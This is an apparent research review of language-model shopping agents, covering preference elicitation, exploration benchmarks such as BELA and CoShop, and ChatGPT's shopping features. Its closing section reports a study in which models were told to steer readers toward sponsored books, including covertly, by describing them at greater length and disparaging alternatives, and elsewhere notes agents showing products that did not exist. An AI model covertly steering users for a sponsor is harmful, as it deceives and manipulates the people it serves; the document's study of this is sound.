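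The simulated user gave no feedback during training, so this agent learned to look up preferences rather than ask about them. The tool scores also depend on knowing the right conversations and products in advance, which is possible in a simulated store but not with live customers. These scores could discourage exploration, because an agent that opens a few other products to see what the shop sells usually gets no credit for it and lowers its average.

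### Exploring before the task

Agents that learn to finish tasks may explore too little in general. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced Task2Quiz, a test in which agents complete tasks in text-based games and then take a quiz about the game world. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 63% of questions about where things were, but only 36% of questions about properties such as whether a box was locked, which an agent discovers by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues think the main cause is that agents have little incentive to explore, but they did not train any models, so they could not test this directly.

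Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested exploration in *Look Before You Leap*. They let agents wander through household, science and crafting simulations without a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Ordinary RL on tasks lowered Qwen3-4B's share from 28.5% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5%, so stronger models can explore well.

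Ye and colleagues' explore-then-act procedure gives the agent a fixed number of steps to explore before it receives its task. The agent then summarises what it found and uses the summary during the task. This did not help a Qwen3-4B agent trained only on tasks, which succeeded 73.9% of the time without exploring first and 73.5% after exploring. They then trained the model on five task episodes for every exploration episode, rewarding it for what it discovered while exploring. Success rose to 77.2% without exploring first and 79.5% after exploring. Too little exploration could hurt performance, since another agent did worse at household tasks when given notes from only ten steps.

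These tests concern environments rather than users. An agent can open every cupboard in a simulated kitchen, but a shopper will answer only a few questions. The procedure could still be useful in a shop if the agent looked through the relevant products before asking its first question.

### ChatGPT's shopping research

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a commercial agent that asks about things such as the budget, who the product is for and which features matter. It then spends a few minutes searching the web for prices, reviews and specifications. During the search, it shows products that the user can mark "More like this" or "Not interested". It can also use what ChatGPT remembers from earlier conversations.

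The agent runs on a version of GPT-5 mini that OpenAI trained with RL for shopping. The training covered reading trusted sites, citing sources and combining information from many pages. OpenAI also designed the agent to revise its search when the user adds a requirement or reacts to a product. The announcement does not describe the rewards or mention whether the training used simulated shoppers, so the training is hard to compare with *ShopSimulator*'s.

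OpenAI tested the agent on difficult requests with many requirements and measured the percentage of recommended products that met them. *OpenAI launches shopping assistant* (Jones, 2025) gives the company's figures as 64% for the agent and 37% for ChatGPT's earlier answers about products. This is a large improvement in meeting requirements, but it does not show how well the agent's questions uncover preferences the user left out.

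OpenAI has since announced, in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), that merchants can send their product data and promotions directly to ChatGPT, which makes the agent less dependent on reading shop pages. The same update added visual browsing and side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI also moved away from its own checkout and let merchants use theirs.

By late October 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* stated that product results appear in ordinary conversations whenever a question suggests that the user wants to shop. The help page advises users to include their budget, preferences and requirements, and to ask for changes if the results don't fit. ChatGPT chooses products using merchants' data, its memory of the user, and responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results. The model's internal knowledge can therefore influence the selection even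 when a catalogue is available. Memory can also lead to poor choices. In the page's example, a user has said that they dislike clowns, so ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes for their dog, although the user might have been happy with one.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* also announced a virtual try-on for clothes and accessories. Shoppers can upload a selfie and see roughly how a coat would look on them, which may help those who don't know what they want until they see it.

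## BELA: learning from one customer to the next

The agents in simulated stores learned through training, which changed their weights. An agent already in use can also learn from its past conversations if its prompt for the next customer includes them. Yang and colleagues built BELA (Benchmark for Experiential Learning and Active exploration) to test this kind of learning. They first posted it in November 2025 and have since added newer models.

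In each episode, the agent sees a list of similar products, questions a simulated customer and recommends one product. The customer reacts to the recommendation, and the next episode begins. At turn t of episode e, the agent can use the history

$$\mathcal{H}_{e,t} = \{\text{all turns of episodes } 1, \dots, e-1\} \cup \{\text{turns } 1, \dots, t-1 \text{ of episode } e\}$$

The part from the current episode lets the agent learn across turns, such as by finding out that a customer needs wide boots and then recommending a wide pair. The part from past episodes lets it learn across episodes. If width decided the last five sales, for example, the agent might start its next conversation by asking about width.

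CAPE and adaptive elicitation also used records of what other people had revealed, but researchers supplied those records. An agent in BELA has only the answers to its own questions.

Yang and colleagues tested three kinds of sequence:

- The customer stays the same and the product category changes. One customer shops for hair gel and then for packaged rice, so the agent should learn the person's general tastes.
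- The category stays the same and the customer changes. The agent can learn how the products compare and which questions separate the customers.
- Both change, so only general lessons carry over, such as which kinds of question get useful answers.

Even with a single customer, much of what the agent learns does not carry over from one product to another. Curly hair matters only for hair gel, and a plant-based diet only for rice, though a preference for environmentally friendly goods could matter for both.

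### Real products and generated customers

Yang and colleagues sampled 100,000 products from a public dataset of Amazon reviews and matched about 70% of them to a standard list of categories. They kept categories with at least 15 products that a shopper might choose between, which they call choice sets. This gave them 71,088 products in 2,030 choice sets.

The customers come from about a million personas that language models wrote for an earlier study. Pairing every persona with every choice set gives about two billion possible shopping trips. One persona is Karen Thompson, a 59-year-old with curly hair. The two scoring models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave her an average score of 95 for a curl cream and 15 for a straightening cream. The benchmark skips a pairing if no product scores at least 60, so that, for example, people with no interest in music do not shop for pianos.

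After a recommendation, the agent can receive one of three kinds of feedback:

- The exact regret, which no real customer could provide.
- A star rating, which is five times the product's score divided by the best available score, rounded to a whole number. If the best product scores 90, one that scores 70 gets four stars and anything above 81 gets five.
- A sentence or two of free text. GPT-4o writes this in the customer's voice after seeing the regret and the three best products, but it must not reveal which product would have been better.

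The scores and the answers were both fairly stable. When the models scored five categories three times, a product's score varied by 4.1 points on average, compared with a standard deviation of 25.4 points between products in the same category. Yang and colleagues put 109 questions to the simulated customers ten times each, and 94.4% of the answers matched the majority answer for that question. Many of the remaining answers differed only in wording, such as "moderately priced" instead of "under $50".

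A stable answer can still be useless to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 327 answers with the personas and rated 74.6% as fitting the description and 19.3% as neutral. The neutral answers presumably include details that the persona does not mention, such as a preference for wild rice. GPT-4o makes up such details without seeing the product scores, and the scores are based only on the persona description, so the best-scoring rice may have nothing to do with the answer.

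### Ten episodes without improvement

The revised benchmark tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 over 10 episodes with 40 random seeds. Their regret fell as they asked more questions within a conversation, but not from one episode to the next.

The first version tested two Claude 4 models (Opus and Sonnet), two Gemini 2.5 models (Flash and Pro) and GPT-4o, with the same customer in every episode. All five did better than choosing at random or recommending the product with the highest Amazon rating, but much worse than an "oracle", a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 that read the full persona and chose a product directly. None of them improved over the episodes, nor did models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families. GPT-4o also didn't improve as it asked more questions within a conversation, so the newer models have at least made progress with learning across turns.

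With GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues varied the kind of feedback, told the model to plan its questions by their expected value, and replaced the old conversations with summaries that the model wrote itself. They also compared the three kinds of sequence. None of this made a statistically significant difference.

They take the result on feedback as evidence that GPT-4o cannot learn from customers' reactions, since even the exact regret did not help. But the product category changed while the customer stayed the same, and the exact regret from recommending a hair gel reveals very little about the customer's taste in almonds. Even an ideal learner might not have gained much from it.

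The agents also tended to ask fewer questions in later episodes, most clearly the two Gemini models. Yang and colleagues call this a major deficiency, because an agent that is doing badly should ask more. But their prompt told the agent to find the best product "while asking the fewest number of questions before being confident", which may explain some of the decline. Fewer questions would also be a good sign if regret stayed low, since an agent that remembers a customer's diet does not need to ask about it again. In *iPrefBench*, pushing agents to ask more raised the success rate, but it also raised the share of unnecessary questions.

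GPT-4o was also poor at judging how good its recommendations were. In the first, fifth and tenth episodes, it had to recommend a product after every question and give its confidence that, for example, the regret was at most 10 points. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, its recommendation meets the target about 80% of the time. GPT-4o was poorly calibrated in all three episodes, and its calibration did not improve with experience. A model like this cannot reliably tell when another question is worth asking. Yang and colleagues ran this test only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence about the calibration of current models.

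It is hard to know how much an agent should improve in ten episodes. The oracle gives the value of knowing the whole persona, but nine conversations about other products would never reveal all of it. In the flight task by Qiu and colleagues, an exact Bayesian learner showed how fast an agent could improve. BELA has no such learner, because no one has a complete list of the possible preferences.

### Trajectories chosen after the fact

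Yang and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an "ideal" trajectory. In the first version, they searched by hand for a run of each episode in which the agent asked about meaningful aspects of the customer and had lower regret than in the previous episode. They then fixed that run as the history for the next episode. Regret over the ten episodes was 45, 22.5, 20, 20, 17.5, 12.5, 8.5, 6.5, 2 and 0.

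The agent's questions also changed. In the first episode, it asked whether the customer wanted solar-powered or low-voltage products. By the sixth, it was asking how the customer weighed sustainability against price, and by the tenth, it was confirming a taste for natural materials.

The same search would produce a falling regret curve even if the agent learned nothing. Suppose the agent's regret is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 on every attempt, regardless of earlier episodes. If the researchers repeat each episode until the regret is lower than in the previous one, it halves on average at each step. Starting from 45, it would average less than 0.1 by the tenth episode. The agent's better questions are not independent evidence of learning, because the researchers also selected for good questions.

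In the revised version, Yang and colleagues ran each episode five times, kept the best run, and found ten such trajectories. This is more systematic, but the selection still has a large effect. For the agent in the example, the best of five attempts would average a regret of about 8, compared with 25 for a single attempt. A real agent has only one conversation with each customer and no measure of its regret until after the recommendation.

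The trajectories show that the simulated conversations can contain useful information and end in good recommendations, but not that an agent could have known which questions to ask. A better test would give an agent one of these histories and average the results of all its later runs, not just the best ones. The history was useful if that average is higher than the average for an agent without it.

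A test with questions written by a person is more convincing, though it covers only one conversation. The customer wanted a desk organiser, and the agent had kept choosing one with a regret of 37.5. The person asked six questions, such as whether the customer preferred trays or vertical files and whether the family shared the desk. With the answers, the agent picked the best of the 26 products.

### Customers written by language models

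The products in BELA are real, but language models wrote the personas, play the customers and determine how much each customer likes each product. So the external environment consists partly of other models' internal knowledge.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study that produced the personas, also examined how realistic they were. It started with 1,000 simulated people for each US state, whose age, sex and race followed census data. Language models then added details with three levels of freedom. At the most restricted level, the model only chose facts such as education and occupation from fixed lists. At the next level, it also added open-ended details such as politics and leisure. At the freest level, it wrote a description in its own words.

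The more the models wrote, the less the simulated people resembled the population. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and voted on their behalf in the 2024 presidential election, personas with only census details came closest to the real result. When the personas had the freest descriptions, the Democrats won every state. The 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, even though their results were probably in the training data. The direction can depend on the model, since one of those tested, Yi-34B, leaned right.

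The drift also affected shopping. As the models added detail, more of the simulated people chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the choices shifted but not which version best matched real shoppers' choices. The descriptions that the models had the most freedom in writing were also more cheerful, and they often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community" but seldom mentioned hardship.

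BELA seems to use this freest kind of persona. Karen Thompson's description, for instance, mentions a warm and welcoming smile. In the sample conversations that Yang and colleagues published, one customer wants sustainable, ethically sourced almonds and another has a plant-based diet. The customer in the ideal trajectory cares about natural materials. These examples are too few to establish how common such tastes are among a million personas, but they are consistent with the drift in the earlier study.

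Yang and colleagues argue that the customers don't need to match a real population, because the benchmark measures the ability to learn. This is reasonable up to a point, since any consistent hidden preferences can test whether an agent uses its experience, and poor results are still informative.

An improvement would be harder to interpret. If most customers like sustainable products, an agent could lower its regret by assuming this from the start, without asking. An agent that did learn over the episodes might be learning how GPT-4o imagines people, which might not help much in a real shop. When GPT-4o is the agent, it questions a customer also played by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o supplied half of each score. The oracle baseline used Claude, which kept it separate from the scoring, but most of the other agents came from the same companies as the scoring models.

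Checking the scores against people would help most. Shoppers could describe themselves, rate the products in a few choice sets and answer the agent's questions. The benchmark would then include some preferences that weren't generated by a model.

### Exploration with a few buttons

Researchers had already found that language models explore poorly in a much simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the chosen arm's reward, so it has to try different arms to find the best one.

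Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems. In the main one, the model chose between five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never returned to it, even with 500 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure. A few unlucky results at the start can cause it, because a model that avoids the button never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

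Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt worked well. GPT-4 explored properly when the prompt suggested exploring, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and listed each button's number of presses and average reward. Without this summary, the same prompt failed. That is a problem for a sales agent, because no one can reduce conversations with different customers to an average for each product.

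Later models are much better at interpreting a record of past results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished history of results for five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled, but GPT-5-mini was always right. When the best choice also depended on the situation, as the best product depends on the customer, even GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression. The models were more useful for suggesting options. In a film recommendation task, a standard bandit algorithm did far better when it chose among candidates from a language model than when it chose among groups based on genre.

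A model that can read a record may still collect a poor one. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model passed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. The helpers are hard to tell apart, since even after 25 questions each, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five. But the UCB rule, which PEBOL also used, chose the better helper much more consistently.

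Part of the difficulty is acting on knowledge the model already has. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly about a bandit problem 87% of the time. Even when their reasoning was correct, they chose the option with the best results so far 64% of the time. With ten options and 50 rounds, the largest model never tried about a third of the options.

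RL made the Gemma models explore more, though still not enough. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), trained models had lower regret than the untrained one but were more likely to abandon the best arm permanently. Average performance can therefore improve while the agent becomes less able to recover from a bad start.

BELA's sequence with one category and changing customers resembles a bandit problem in which each product is an arm. But the agent has only ten episodes and 26 desk organisers, so it cannot try every product even once. It has to generalise from the product descriptions and the customers' answers, so an exploration rule that works well for choosing among buttons would not be enough.

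### Later models in games with hidden rules

No BELA results seem to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, but those models do learn across episodes in another test. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games written with hidden rules that a model could not know from training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Each agent played a game for five or ten episodes with its weights fixed.

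The table shows the average score and the learning gain, which is the scores in the last two or three episodes minus those in the first two or three. All the models used OpenCode, a program that lets an agent keep files and run code.

| Model | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
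| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Most of this gain comes from experience. In a separate comparison without OpenCode, Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when its prompt contained the complete record of earlier episodes and 0.3 points when it did not. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with the record and lost 5.1 without it.

The form of the record also mattered. With Kimi K3, complete records generally worked better than lessons or rules the model extracted from them. In one game about making gems, Claude Opus 5 used a method that rewrites its instructions after each episode. After one combination failed, the rewritten instructions ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. But two of the methods that used summaries had higher average scores with Opus 5 than complete records did.

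The software around the model had a large effect. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points with OpenCode and 27.1 with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Li and colleagues think OpenCode did better than the simpler methods because it is flexible, letting the model check old results or run a calculation before it acts. BELA's standard prompt gives the agent the history and asks for one line with a question or a recommendation. The same models might do better at BELA if they could search their notes on earlier customers.

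People still explored more than the agents did. In games that stayed the same, the agents' consecutive attempts were more alike than those of the three best human players. After a setback, these players beat their previous record on the next attempt in 33% of cases, compared with 22% for the agents. Averaged over all the games, the best human records also peaked higher than any agent's (84.3 against 81.8), although Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human in some games. But the researchers picked each human record from 21 to 30 players after the scores were known. This favours the humans, much as the search for good runs favoured BELA's ideal trajectories.

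Two of the games are close to elicitation. In one, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from which dishes he accepts. GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu in one run, while Kimi K3 used the king's reactions to decide which property of the food to test next. In the other game, the player has to please a series of bosses. Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning.

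Changing the characters or the layout between episodes generally slowed learning, even though the rules stayed the same. Sonnet 5's average improvement per episode fell from 4.9 points to 2.2, and Opus 5's fell from 4.1 to 3.5. Customers in a shop differ from one another more than these episodes do, and they do not share one hidden rule. The games also give exact, repeatable feedback, while an agent that hears a customer's remark about a hair gel may still be unsure what was wrong with the gel.

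## CoShop: preferences that form while the user sees products

People can only answer a question about a feature if they already have a preference about it. Most of the simulated users in earlier tests had complete profiles from the start, so the agent's main task was to find the right question. Saracay and colleagues argue that real shoppers often start without complete preferences. A beginner who wants hiking boots won't have a preference about lug depth until somebody explains lugs or shows them two different soles, so rephrasing the question will not help.

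Designers of search tools had a similar idea long before language models. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) recommends showing people real options and inviting criticism, such as "I like this but cheaper", because abstract questions give them too little context. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the priorities people stated in a survey with their ratings of chatbot responses. The priorities did not predict how much the length of a response affected a person's ratings, but written requests for shorter or longer answers did. The survey had not asked about length, so this also shows how a fixed list of priorities can miss something that matters to people.

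### Questions, examples and explanations

CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences", models a user who starts with few preferences and forms more during the conversation. At turn t, the user has a preference state S_t, the set of features they have an opinion about so far. The agent's next message can add features to this set, but only if it gives the user what they need to form an opinion. Saracay and colleagues sort features into three types, using names from economists' work on what buyers need to know to judge a product.

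| Type of feature | Example | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Size | A question, an example or an explanation |
| Experience | A gathered waist | Seeing an example |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | A technical explanation |

If the agent asks about an experience or credence feature without giving the matching help, the user can only say they don't know yet or ask for an explanation. A feature's type depends on the user. A dressmaker could answer the question about viscose at once, so viscose would be a search feature for them.

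### Twenty-five people choosing a sweater

Saracay and colleagues checked whether people behave like this by asking 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. Participants filled in an online form about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help answered again after seeing it.

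Every participant asked for help with at least one of the ten features. Eleven of them (44%) asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the rest asked for only one kind of help. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone.

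This is good evidence that questions alone are often not enough, but weaker evidence about the effect of the help. The form offered examples and explanations beside every question, so some people may have asked for them out of curiosity. Any written answer counted as a preference, and no comparison group had to answer a second time without help. Some participants might have named a neckline without help if pressed. The study also did not test whether the new preferences lasted or led to better choices.

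### From a conversation to a purchase

CoShop is a benchmark that places CoPref users in three simulated shops. Its catalogues come from public data on H&M clothing, MovieLens films and Goodreads books. Each catalogue has 100 simulated users, each representing a real customer. The target is a product that the customer recently bought, watched or read, and the simulated user's preferences are the target's features. If the customer bought a black cotton dress, the simulated user will turn out to want black and cotton.

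| | H&M | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 37,570 | 26,637 | 39,050 |
| Features that apply to a typical target | 36.7 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Search features | 6.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Experience features | 21.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Credence features | 9.1 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

The user's first message gives a few search features, just too few for an ordinary search to find the target. Each episode then has four stages:

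1. Conversation. The agent has up to five turns with the user. It can search the catalogue and look at 50 results, ask 20 questions and show the user 10 products.
2. Research. The agent works alone and can look at 250 more results.
3. Report. The agent recommends five products and describes them.
4. Selection. The user picks one product, judging only by the report and the preferences formed so far.

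The main score is team accuracy, the share of episodes in which the user picks the target. This requires the agent to find the target and the user to know enough to recognise it among five similar products.

Saracay and colleagues tested five models under three conditions. In the first, the agent received all the user's preferences at the start. In the second, the user formed preferences during the conversation, but every feature was a search feature, so questions were enough. The third used the full CoPref user. The table shows team accuracy, with averages over the three catalogues.

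| Model | All preferences given, average | Questions enough, average | CoPref, average | CoPref, H&M | CoPref, films | CoPref, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 51% | 28% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 28% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 36% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 30% | 19% | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 33% | 16% | 33% | 15% | 1% |

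Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 94.3% to 27.6% when it had to learn the preferences through conversation. In that setting, no model scored above 56% in any shop.

GPT-5.2's results are the clearest evidence for the paper's argument. The model scored 62.7% when given all the preferences and 57.0% when it could get them by asking, a drop of only 5.7 points. Its score fell to 27.7% when the user needed an example or an explanation to form many of the preferences.

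The results with full preferences only partly support the claim that agents are excellent at search. GPT-5.2 found the right film only 31% of the time even with every preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of context in 96 of 100 film and book runs. GPT-4.1 mini often kept searching after reaching its limit, which is why it could score higher after a conversation than with a full list of preferences.

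Most failures happened before the user had to choose. On H&M, GPT-5.2 included the target among its five recommendations in 65% of episodes, and the user picked it in 56% of all episodes. The agent therefore failed to find the target in 35% of episodes, and the user failed to recognise it in another 9%. Both kinds of failure can arise when the agent has not helped the user form preferences, because the user is then less able to recognise the target and the agent has less information to search with.

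### Where the conversations went wrong

The agents' prompt described the three situations a user might be in and recommended examples and explanations for two of them. All five models showed examples, but the median number of explanations was zero for every model. Saracay and colleagues conclude that no agent unlocked any credence features. This is too strong, because in both sample conversations they publish, the shopper asks about fabrics, the agent explains them, and the shopper decides on cotton. The agents gave explanations when asked but did not volunteer them, which is little use to a shopper who doesn't know what to ask about.

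The instructions may have contributed to this. They told agents to keep their messages and feature explanations brief, but the simulated user counted an explanation only if it was at least a paragraph long and covered the value the user would want. A one-sentence explanation that deep lugs suit mud would have received no credit.

In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed example products that did not exist. The rate was 31% for gpt-oss-120b, and the other three agents almost never did this. More often, an agent showed a real product but described only the features the user had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about a suitable product and the agent repeated what it had said.

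GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to end conversations too early. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and then typically looked through 190 products on its own. GPT-4.1 mini typically used all five turns and looked through only 40 products, yet had the best average score. Looking at more products could not make up for preferences the user had not formed. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something they had already said.

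In one published conversation, searching the catalogue earlier could have saved GPT-5.2 some questions. The shopper wants a simple A-line dress with no hood or pockets, and this version of the test allows ten turns. GPT-5.2 asks all 20 of its questions, several of them about pockets again, before it searches and shows six black dresses. After seeing them, the shopper asks for a collar, a gathered waist and a price of at most $40, and the next search finds the target. With the same shopper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asks eight questions, shows no dresses and fails.

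### Fuller descriptions and purchase history

Saracay and colleagues tried a crude remedy. Whenever an agent showed a product during the conversation, a program replaced the product description with one that listed all the features in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of preferences that users formed rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 19% to 30%.

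These are large gains from information the agents already had. But the simulated user notices and remembers every feature it is shown, and a real shopper would not read through 77 features of a sweater. A better agent would need to choose the two or three features most likely to matter. Expected information gain could help it choose if the calculation accounted for features the user can only judge by seeing them.

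Both tested models were less accurate in all three shops when they had access to the customer's past purchases or ratings, although Saracay and colleagues describe the effect as minimal gains. GPT-4.1 mini's average accuracy fell from 36% to 24%. Its users also formed fewer preferences, so the agent may have relied on the records instead of showing products. In *Shopping Companion*, GPT-5 benefited from a user's old conversations, but those contained preferences for the current purchase.

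### How far the simulated shoppers resemble real ones

CoShop decides which features a user can answer questions about from purchase statistics, not from what people said in the sweater study. For a feature with the target value v, it calculates

$$s = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{catalogue}}(v)}{p_{\text{user}}(v)}$$

where the two probabilities are the share of the catalogue and the share of the customer's past purchases that have this value. A score below −1 makes it a search feature, a score from −1 up to 1 an experience feature, and anything higher a credence feature. Suppose 20% of the catalogue is black. If half of a customer's purchases were black, the score is −1.3, so the simulated user can say at once that they want black. If a quarter were black, the score is −0.3, and the user has to see something black first.

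This rule is a reasonable way to detect strong habits, but it produces some unrealistic shoppers. If at least half of the products in the catalogue have a value, a customer cannot choose it more than twice as often as the catalogue offers it, so it can never count as a search feature, however obvious the preference is. This may be why none of the H&M users can say whether they want something waterproof until they see an example. A value the customer has never bought before counts as a credence feature, and the author's name is one for all 100 Goodreads users, although real readers can name an author they would like to read without first being given a paragraph of explanation.

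In the sweater study, credence features were rare and mostly concerned shoulder style and belts or ties. In CoShop, they make up about a quarter of the features of a typical H&M target. CoShop therefore probably understates how useful questions are with real shoppers, although the sweater study still suggests that questions alone are not enough.

A language model also has to work out which features the agent's message refers to. It agreed with human judges on 74% of the 50 questions checked. It tended to err by missing the relevant feature, so the user sometimes said "I don't know yet" about a preference they had. Saracay and colleagues tried having agents name the catalogue features themselves, but the agents invented feature names and did even worse. The misreadings may still matter, but they cannot easily explain GPT-5.2's fall from 57.0% to 27.7%, because the same language model read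 the messages in the condition where questions were enough.

Using a past purchase as the target makes scoring simple, but the customer might have been just as happy with another dress. When Saracay and colleagues gave credit for similar products, GPT-5.2's users scored 92 out of 100 on H&M, compared with 68 for products picked at random from a search on the opening request. In many of its failures with clothes, the chosen product was therefore similar to the target. On books, the scores were 77 and 76, so the agent did barely better than random picks from the search.

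In CoPref, one good example is also enough to form a preference, which then never changes. Both assumptions make the simulated users easier to help than real people. *AcCoRD* tests something similar with different simulated users. Its "triggered" preferences appear only when the agent mentions a particular product feature, such as the carbon-fibre plate in a running shoe. In the shopping tasks, agents scored 0.09 to 0.30 on satisfying these preferences, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for fixed preferences that a question could uncover. The tasks contain only about 35 triggered preferences, but the gap is large and appears in all five models.

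### Training a model to help intentions form

Saracay and colleagues did not train an agent on their users. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on simulated users for writing and drawing, with a different model of how preferences form. Each simulated user has a tree of intentions that runs from general to specific. A user might first want a poem about an animal, then realise that the animal should be a pet, and only then that it should be a cat.

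The user can only express intentions they have already discovered. A user who has not yet discovered that they want a cat will answer "What type of pet?" vaguely, but a draft about a cat, or a direct question about cats, lets them recognise what they want. A draft about a dog also brings them closer to that discovery, because seeing the wrong animal narrows the possibilities.

To build the trees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the requirements that a finished story, article or drawing met and then made them gradually more general. Each response by the assistant earns the reward

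$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\, n - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

The first term counts the intentions the user has discovered after the response, and the second counts those discovered before it. The last term is a length penalty, where n is the length of the response, τ is the length allowed without penalty and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. A response that brings out two intentions but has a length penalty of 0.4 gets a reward of 1.6. The model receives this reward at every turn, as it does the bonus that Wan and colleagues added for learning about the user.

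Kim and colleagues used the reward to select good conversations and pairs of better and worse responses, then trained two small models on them. On creative writing, Qwen3-8B's discovery score was 35.2% without training, 39.0% with a prompt to help users explore, and 44.0% after SFT and DPO. The same prompt did not help Llama 3.1 8B, which responded by asking questions the simulated users could not answer. CollabLLM, which had learned mainly to ask clarifying questions, also asked questions they could not answer.

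The training also had to teach the model when to stop exploring. Without this training, Qwen kept revising a single draft, even when the user's feedback was vague. After SFT alone, it offered options or asked questions at almost every turn. Adding DPO produced a better balance between exploring and revising, which matters because some intentions only come up once the user has a developed draft to react to.

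In one test, 75 people, split between three models, wrote a story, poem or essay. Of those using the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. The difference between the trained and untrained models is about one person. People also spent less time with the trained model. Some wrote that it seemed to anticipate what they wanted, but others found its options overwhelming or too standardised.

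Kim and colleagues found that preferences really reversed after forming in only 4 of the 75 conversations, so CoPref's assumption of stable preferences seems acceptable for one short session, at least in writing tasks. A shopper might still change their mind after seeing the price or wearing the boots.

### Revealing a preference or steering it

When a shopper sees a collared dress and realises that they want a collar, the dress may have revealed an existing preference or created a new one. CoShop cannot distinguish between the two, even though its users supposedly construct their preferences, because it fixes the target before the conversation starts. The agent can affect when the user becomes aware of a preference, but not what the preference is. Kim and colleagues state the same assumption about their own users, and acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over people who start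 with no direction.

An experiment with real people shows how large that influence can be. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. A randomly chosen fifth of the products counted as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no promotion score zero.

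| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without the user noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

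If the conversations had only revealed existing tastes, people would have chosen sponsored books about 20% of the time. What the model wrote about those books had a large effect on people's choices, while showing them first in the chat had little effect. When the model tried to persuade people, it used an average of 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than another book. It succeeded most often when it also warned people about the alternatives or described them flatly.

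Fuller descriptions also improved results in CoShop, but the program described every product in the same detail. An agent that fully describes the soles of one pair of boots but gives another pair a single dull sentence is using the same technique to steer the shopper.

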